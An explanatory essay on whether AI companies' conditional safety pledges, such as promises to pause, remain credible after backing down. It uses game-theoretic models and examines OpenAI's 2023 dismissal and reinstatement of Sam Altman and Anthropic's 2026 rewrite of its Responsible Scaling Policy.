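# Credibility of AI safety commitments after a company or its leaders have backed down

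## What it takes for a promise to pause to be believed

A conditional safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement that it will take a specified safety step if a specified condition, the trigger, is met. The step is often a pause, a temporary stop to training or deployment. Most of the best-known AI companies have published such commitments since 2023. Some have since backed down, which means they publicly failed to carry out, withdrew or reversed a commitment or threat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its pledge to pause in 2026, and in November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reinstated a chief executive it had dismissed days earlier. Outsiders then have to decide how credible the next commitment is. Credibility is the probability that observers assign to follow-through, which means carrying out the promised step once the trigger is met.

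### What a developer can pause

A frontier developer builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) instead uses a definition based on ability, in which the model must come close to or exceed the average of the most capable existing models and must differ from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities.

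Training is the long computation that sets a model's numerical parameters, or weights, and deployment gives people access to the trained model. A developer pauses training by stopping current runs and delaying scheduled ones. It pauses deployment by holding back a new model or withdrawing one already on sale. Alaga and Schuett propose that the developer also restrict access to similar models and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else quickly builds the same thing. A company that pauses deployment loses sales but can keep improving its models. If it pauses training instead, it can keep selling its existing models while its rivals move ahead.

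The scope of a promise to pause deployment depends on what "deploy" means. Under the California law it means making a model available to a third party, so a company could pause deployment and still use the model in-house, even to help build the next one. METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, set a stricter standard in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), writing that a developer unable to stop a model from helping with bioweapons should not deploy it internally either.

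Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version since replaced, shows how a full commitment works. Among other triggers, it required a stricter tier of safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If these failed too, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was the risk of theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until security was good enough. Training could then resume even if protections against misuse by customers were not in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

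A pause differs from a halt, which has no planned resumption, and from pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### Why the promises appeared in 2023

Anthropic published its first policy on September 19, 2023, and METR set out the general idea a week later. The idea appealed because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on the condition. Someone who expected catastrophe soon would expect the condition to bring real restrictions, while someone who thought the worry overblown would expect little more than a round of tests. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, adds two practical benefits. Companies can start work early on the safeguards they know they will need, and regulators can later adopt rules that companies have already tried.

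Anthropic also had a competitive motive. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to solve the safety problems because it could not scale further until it did. It hoped that if other developers adopted the same standard, they would compete on safety in a "race to the top".

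Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counted all developers and not only the original sixteen, listed twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Some were more binding than others. OpenAI's early framework barred further development of any model that still scored above "high" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which allowed it to add protocols instead of pausing.

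In its proposal, revised in October 2023, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. An earlier set of pledges supports that caution. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, beginning in July 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check what a company had done.

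### Promises, threats and predictions

A listener has to believe different things to accept "we will stop if X", "we will stop unless you do Y" and "we expect to stop", although the three can sound alike in a press interview.

"We will stop if X" is a promise of restraint. Its trigger is usually a fact about the company's own model, so keeping the promise means accepting the burden of a pause whatever anyone else does. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, the classic study of threats and bargaining, suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. Most published pledges to pause don't meet this definition, because the company that made the promise can release itself from it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, observes that developers revise their commitments unilaterally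 and that no forum exists in which they must justify their safety decisions.

"We will stop unless you do Y" is a threat, and someone else's choice determines whether it is triggered. For Schelling, the mark of a threat is that the speaker would plainly rather not carry it out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, notes that a threat burdens the speaker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A threat also needs to include a promise not to act if the other side complies. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, shows that a threat's force is proportional to the chance that the speaker acts if defied, minus the chance that the speaker acts even if the other side complies. Suppose a developer threatens to stop training unless the government requires safety tests of every company. If officials put the chance of a stop at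 60 percent when they refuse and 55 percent when they agree, the threat gives them almost no reason to agree. They must believe that the company would stop if they refused and continue if they agreed.

"We expect to stop" is a prediction. Schelling calls such a statement a "warning", meaning that the speaker points out what it would have reason to do anyway. Listeners need evidence about the speaker's incentives, but they don't have to wonder whether it would keep its word against its own interest. If the company carries on, its prediction was wrong, but it hasn't broken a promise. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, advises companies to explain their plans while keeping them distinct from binding commitments. A company that blurs the two can gain the goodwill that comes with a promise and later claim that it only made a forecast.

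Different audiences want different things from a pledge. Staff may have joined because of it, and they can leave if the company breaks it. Customers want to know whether a product they depend on might vanish, and investors want to know whether the company would really give up revenue. Governments may hold off on regulation if they trust the pledge. Rivals may slow down in response or try to get ahead. The public mostly acts through these other groups, as voters and buyers. As Myerson points out, a reputation exists only in other people's opinions, so it restrains an actor only if the actor benefits from those people's trust. A pledge to pause that reassures safety researchers may alarm a shareholder, and losing the trust of either can hurt the company.

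### Why a sensible promise can become unattractive

A company may no longer want to keep a promise when it falls due, even if the promise was wise when made and the company's aims haven't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there can announce that it will never pay for dams. But people know that once houses stand there, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway and the government builds the dams.

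Their patent example is closer to the case of AI. Inventors invest because they expect a patent. Once the invention exists, the patent is no longer needed to encourage it, and society would do better to let everyone use the invention freely. A pledge to pause likewise brings the company much of its benefit early, by attracting staff and reassuring officials who might otherwise have written stricter rules. By the time the condition for pausing is met, those people have already made their choices, and the company still faces the losses from pausing.

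The algebra is short. Let S be the overall payoff, let π₁ and π₂ be the policymaker's choices now and later, and let x₁ and x₂ be what other people do in each period, with X₁ and X₂ the rules by which they respond. A policymaker who waits and picks π₂ on the day solves

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

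That term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behavior, x₁, through expectations. When the policymaker sets the later policy, x₁ has already happened, so a policymaker who does whatever is best from then on ignores the term.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the two economists' work stresses that the result holds even when policymakers share the public's objectives. Backing down is therefore weak evidence of bad faith on its own. Unlike the government in the flood-plain story, an AI developer may also have the excuse that it has since learned something new about its models or its rivals. *Popular information* also describes the usual remedy, which was to change who decides, as several countries did by handing monetary policy to independent central bankers.

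### The follow-through rule

The argument comes down to an inequality. An actor follows through when

B + P ≥ C,

where B is the benefit of pausing as the developer itself values it when the trigger arrives, P is the penalty for backing down, and C is the cost of pausing. Much of P is audience cost, the penalty an actor suffers for committing in public and then backing down, beyond what it would suffer had it never committed. Schelling showed why the size of the penalty matters. In one of his games a player gains 2 by breaking his commitment, so a penalty of 1 changes nothing. The other player sees that he will break it anyway, and the commitment is simply a loss that he would impose on himself.

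Observers cannot look up the values of B, P and C, so they have to estimate the chance that the inequality holds. That estimate is the promise's credibility, and it can fall for several reasons. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Situation | B | P | C | B + P − C | Does the developer pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it makes the promise, as observers see it | 6 | 5 | 10 | +1 | Yes |
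| The cost rises | 6 | 5 | 13 | −2 | No |
| The benefit falls | 3 | 5 | 10 | −2 | No |
| The penalty shrinks | 6 | 2 | 10 | −2 | No |
| Observers learn that the developer never valued the pause as they thought | 3 | 5 | 10 | −2 | No |

Pausing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when competition tightens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how one developer's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. A lone pause also prevents less harm if rivals would build the dangerous system anyway. METR foresaw this in 2023 and proposed an escape clause, a provision written in advance that releases an actor from a commitment in stated circumstances. The penalty for breaking the promise shrinks when the people who would have imposed it leave, lose interest or lose power. In January 2025, for instance, an executive order revoked the previous administration's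 federal AI safety requirements, which removed some of the outside pressure on developers.

The last row of the table has the same numbers as the row for a falling benefit but means something very different. A company that didn't pause because the cost had risen may well keep its next promise when costs are lower. If it never cared as much as people believed, its other promises are less credible too. Observers who see only that the company did not pause cannot tell which explanation is right, so they rely on its reputation, which is what they infer from its past conduct about how it will behave next. In particular, they try to judge its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear costs to carry out a commitment or threat. Formal models of reputation often contrast a committed type, who nearly always follows through, with an actor who does so only when it benefits.

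A developer can try to settle doubts about its promise to pause with a costly signal, an act that an uncommitted developer would lose too much by imitating. It can also admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access like an employee's, who could tell others whether the condition for pausing has been met.

### Three ways of backing down

The simplest way for a company to back down is to do nothing when the trigger is reached. Observers can then infer that B + P was less than C at the time, but only if they know the trigger has been reached, and the company often decides whether it has. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. So a failure to act could go unnoticed for a long time.

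Rewriting the promise before the trigger arrives, as Anthropic did in 2026, is easier to see. Anthropic has not failed to pause a dangerous model, so it can fairly argue that it broke no promise and was open about its intentions. The rule also suggests a less generous reading. A developer that expects to break its promise later has reason to rewrite it now if the penalty for an early edit is smaller than the penalty for an open breach. California's law widens the gap between those penalties. It requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework, but allows a material change if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can also weaken a pledge through a series of edits, none large enough to cause an outcry, much as an opponent using what Slantchev describes as "salami tactics" advances by steps too small to set off a threatened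 response.

A developer can also act and then reverse its decision, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, although that decision was a dismissal and not a pause. The developer suffers some of the harm that comes from acting and then a further penalty for backing down, which suggests that its promise was not empty from the start. It may have misjudged how much acting would hurt it, or the people who made the decision may have lacked the power to make it last. In the second case, observers learn more about who controls the organization than about its values.

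## Two reversals: the OpenAI board in 2023 and Anthropic's policy in 2026

OpenAI's board and Anthropic both backed down in public, but for different reasons. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. It agreed to take him back on November 21 because it could not sustain its decision. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because its leaders had come to think pausing would be unwise. It published a set of plans and recommendations in place of the pledge.

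### What OpenAI's directors could legally do

On paper, the directors had more freedom than the board of almost any other large technology company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization, including the part that sold products, after a 2019 restructuring to raise money from investors. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors owned no stake in the company. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity.

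A nonprofit has no owners who can overrule its board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among such a board's most important jobs, and that directors may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. He was a paid witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, took a similar view of the directors' powers. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", which did not require them to prove misconduct.

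### Altman's dismissal and return

Four of the board's six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. The other two members were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The four wrote in a public statement that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it hard for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and within days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear.

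The directors did not explain their reasons, so others supplied an explanation. McCauley later testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI's work depended on. It soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. More than 750 OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join them there, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an account of evidence from the 2026 trial.

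Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Resigning would normally have cost them their income and split up their teams, but now they could move together to an employer with plenty of money and computers. One signatory was in the United States on a temporary work visa while waiting for permanent residence, and might have had to leave the country if he lost his job. In a November 20 post collected by Search Engine Journal, he wrote that he was confident he and his colleagues would "be taken care of", and that the board should resign.

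Accounts still differ on how hard Microsoft pushed. A lawyer for Musk argued at the trial that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement. He testified that he wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had asked the directors for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and others if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The directors would have been in much the same position either way, because Microsoft's preparations were enough to give the staff another place to work.

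The directors agreed to rehire Altman four days after dismissing him. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor became chairman, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The independent directors owned no stake in OpenAI, so they would have lost nothing personally if its value had collapsed. But holding firm could have damaged the mission. The board couldn't stop employees from leaving, and if most of them had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building the same technology for a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would have had little left to supervise.

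The board also handled the matter badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed. Even Murati, whom they chose as interim chief executive, was in touch with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the decision to remove him. If the board had secured allies and explained its decision, it might have held out. So the episode shows that the legal right to remove a chief executive was not enough, but not that an OpenAI board could never remove one.

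### How far safety was among the motives

OpenAI's official account all but rules out safety as the reason the board removed Altman. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024). The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

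Toner and McCauley described the problem differently in a joint statement after the review, saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

Several of the people involved testified in 2026, when Musk's suit came to trial. Toner said that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, rather than any single act, had led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff. She said doubts about the board's control of the business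 were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Some of the testimony concerned safety directly. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati said under oath that Altman had made a false statement to her about the safety standards for a new model. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that after Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, Altman misled another director into thinking that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," ABC7 News reported.

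WilmerHale's finding is compatible with most of this testimony. The firm's conclusion implies that no particular dangerous product prompted the dismissal, and none of the directors has claimed otherwise. But a part-time board can supervise safety only if the chief executive tells it the truth. If the directors could not rely on what he told them, they had a safety problem even if every product on sale was harmless. That seems the most likely reading, though the evidence on both sides has weaknesses. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale separated trust from safety. The witnesses testified two and a half years after the events, in a suit brought by the owner of a competing company. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict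 doesn't settle why the directors acted, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

The directors had not promised to remove Altman if some trigger occurred, so his dismissal did not test a conditional safety commitment. But anyone who had counted on the board to enforce a pause against management's wishes had reason to reconsider. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. OpenAI later dissolved her team, and she left the company.

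### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's reversal was much slower. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic classed its model at the time, Claude 2, as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

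In bold type on the second page of its policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new ..." whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with the safeguards for the next level. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods, and at least every three months. If a test set off a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training. Anthropic would also manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and its partners would keep access to existing models during that time.

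Anthropic expected most updates to the policy to be "incremental", such as a new level or a modified test. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. In its statement to the British government, it described the protocols as something "we are unilaterally adopting".

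The company then revised the policy three times before rewriting it in 2026. The table draws on the change log Anthropic published with version 3.0.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Pledge to pause or delay if safeguards lag; promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | General argument that a model is far enough below a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance; longest gap between full assessments grows from three months to six; one autonomy threshold becomes a prompt for more testing |
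| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and for AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; no general pledge to pause |

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of the smaller edits. It made the change in version 2.2, for example, because it thought the danger from weapons came mainly from many users getting around a model's protections, and much less from one employee stealing the model. Version 2.1 mattered more for the pledge to pause. In that version, Anthropic dropped its promise to have the next level's tests ready by the time it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it did less than two months later, in May 2025. It never fully specified what ASL-4 would require. Nobody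 can easily hold a company to safeguards it hasn't specified, so the pledge was already becoming vague when it would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic kept the pledge through all three edits. Version 2.2 still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In it, Anthropic also said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it no longer believed this about the more demanding safeguards.

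### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now among the industry recommendations. They include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously required of itself for the most capable systems. Anthropic writes that it will promote these recommendations, "[b]ut we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

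The policy still contains a narrower promise to delay, in an appendix about competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. It does not promise to delay in the case that worries it most, in which less careful competitors are close behind.

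Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards, including the automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures.

Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which it will publish every three to six months to describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are active and why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because competitors are creating similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, must both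 approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, although Anthropic says it is working toward regular reviews.

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic calls these public goals on which it will grade itself, and says they are not "hard commitments". It will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

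### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but society is exposed to the risk from all models together. Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

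In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic had taken precautions anyway, but such ambiguous results did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

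Anthropic considered keeping the pledge and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That is a good point, because a pledge with such loose definitions would have misled people for longer.

The argument about pausing alone is harder to assess because it rests on a forecast. Anthropic was predicting that a pause might be required and do harm, and it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The footnote about other companies' models shows that by 2023 Anthropic had already considered the risks from competitors and declined to treat them as an excuse.

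### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who published a primer on such pledges in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He thinks a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He had hoped for benefits such as earlier work on safeguards and tested rules for regulators. In his view, these did not depend on ironclad pledges, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had set for itself. He credits the policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

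Karnofsky thinks that fixed promises are dangerous when nobody knows enough to choose them well. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models from state hackers by then without a pause that might last for years. That prospect was also distorting the company's judgment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund summarize the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone in the political conditions of 2026 would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right one day, but doubts that anyone can define the circumstances in advance. To the complaint that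 a pledge means nothing if its maker can revise it at any time, he replies that the change took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. He does wish the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment.

Critics fault the company for giving that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, makes their case most fully and collects many of the exchanges. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. When someone complained in an earlier discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions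 were "very clear" and that the complainant could not have read it. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He wrote that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' remarks in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than was sensible, and counted himself among those at fault. But he disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked and so make them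 easier to write into law.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep following the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of a promise he thinks it should never have made. Zvi likewise thought it better to break the commitments openly in advance than silently later. The critics argue that a company can be right to withdraw a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it. They also object to Anthropic's continued use of the word "commit" and think it should say "intend" instead.

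Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, take a position in between. Their first reaction was negative, and they still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn public attention that a Risk Report admitting to high risk will not. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote to version 2 let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They agree that the competitive problem is real and prefer honesty about it to a pledge that the company would not have kept. They also fault Anthropic for failing to correct people who took the pledge to be binding, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments too, without publishing similar reports. They suggest that Anthropic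 could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its roadmap.

The policy's wording partly supports both sides. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, and it followed that procedure. By its own assessment, the policy had not yet required a pause, so in that narrow sense Anthropic broke no rule. But in 2023 it had told people to expect incremental changes, and had described only one situation, an emergency, in which it foresaw loosening the policy substantially. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the policy therefore had good reason to expect the central pledge to stay. Removing it was not an incremental change, and the emergency had not happened.

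### Lacking power and changing one's mind

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive and reversed themselves within four days. There is little sign that they had been persuaded their complaints were wrong. Toner and McCauley repeated them four months later in their statement on the review, and again under oath in 2026. The directors had instead changed their estimate of what the dismissal would do to the organization. An outsider weighing a future promise from OpenAI's board therefore has to consider who could defeat the directors, as well as whether they are sincere. In 2023 the board faced a popular chief executive, employees who could leave together, and a partner with the money to hire them all. A promise that those groups supported would be much safer than one the board had to impose on them.

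Anthropic rewrote its pledge before the conditions for a pause had been met. Its leaders had the authority to keep the pledge, and no investor or group of employees is known to have forced them to change it. They could not make competitors stop, but that limited what a pause would achieve, not whether they could carry one out. So there is little reason to doubt that Anthropic could pause if its leaders wanted to. But if they will withdraw any promise they come to think unwise, outsiders learn little more from a promise than from asking what the leaders currently believe.

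It also matters when they came to believe it, and Anthropic's defenders give different answers. The company says circumstances changed. It had hoped for clearer tests and more active governments, and got neither. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, wrote that "[w]e misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". If so, the expected benefit of pausing alone fell, and a promise made in better conditions might hold. Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core aim, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had always spoken of the pledges this way. That clears Karnofsky of inconsistency, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the pledge. If the people who made it agreed with him, they never valued a pause as highly as their readers supposed, and better conditions would do much less to make the next promise believable.

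## How a public commitment makes backing down expensive

A promise is more credible if withdrawing it would hurt the leaders who made it. Political scientists have studied this effect mainly in disputes between countries. A president who publicly threatens another country and then does nothing may lose support at home, so the other country has some reason to take the threat seriously. This loss of support is called an audience cost. Most later work on audience costs starts from a model that James Fearon published in 1994.

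### Fearon's model

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of waiting. Two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each chooses to attack, back down or escalate, which here means holding its position while the public confrontation continues. If either attacks, both receive their payoffs from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the side that backed down incurs an audience cost that grows with the length of the confrontation. Each side knows how much a war would harm it but can only guess how much it would harm its opponent.

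Özyurt (2014) restates the payoffs in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*. The winner gets v, each side loses w in a war, and a side that backs down at time t loses c × t, where c is the rate at which its audience cost grows. Suppose a state would lose 20 in a war and its audience cost grows by 2 a week. After three weeks, it would lose only 6 by backing down, so it would much rather back down than fight. After week ten, it would lose more by backing down than by fighting, so it will fight, even though it would have preferred to back down at the start.

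A state that never intended to fight has good reason to back down early, while doing so does it little harm. As weeks pass, more of the bluffers back down, so the rival can infer that a state still holding out is more likely to be one that would fight. The rival learns much less from a private assurance, because a bluffer can give one without risking anything.

In Fearon's model, military strength has no direct effect once a crisis begins, because both sides took account of it when they decided to enter. From then on, the outcome depends on whose audience punishes backing down more. Suppose two states are contesting a prize worth 10, war would cost each of them 20, and each knows the other would back down if that were the better choice. The first state's audience cost grows by 2 a week and the second's by 1, so the first is locked in after ten weeks and the second after twenty. The second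 state can see that the first will be locked in sooner and that waiting will only make its own retreat worse, so it concedes at once. The first state, whose audience is harsher, gets the whole prize without incurring any audience cost.

A pledge to pause resembles this only in part. The penalty for backing down also grows over time, because a company that has repeated its pledge to recruits, officials and reporters for two years has more people to disappoint than when it published the policy. But the developer has no single opponent who will concede if it waits long enough. A threat to stop unless a government acts comes closer.

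### The penalty in a single decision

The follow-through rule, B + P ≥ C, gives a simpler version with no waiting. Suppose observers think the cost of pausing, C, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the developer values the benefit of pausing, B, at 2. Without a penalty (P = 0), the developer pauses whenever the cost is 2 or less, which is 20 percent of the time. A penalty of 1 raises the cutoff to 3 and the chance of follow-through to 30 percent. A penalty of 3 raises the cutoff to 5 and the chance to 50 percent.

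A penalty of 3 changes behavior only among developers whose cost of pausing is between 2 and 5, so all of the extra credibility comes from them. A developer whose cost is below 2 would have paused anyway. One whose cost is 7 carries on and accepts the penalty, because pausing would lose it 5 on balance, compared with 3 for backing down.

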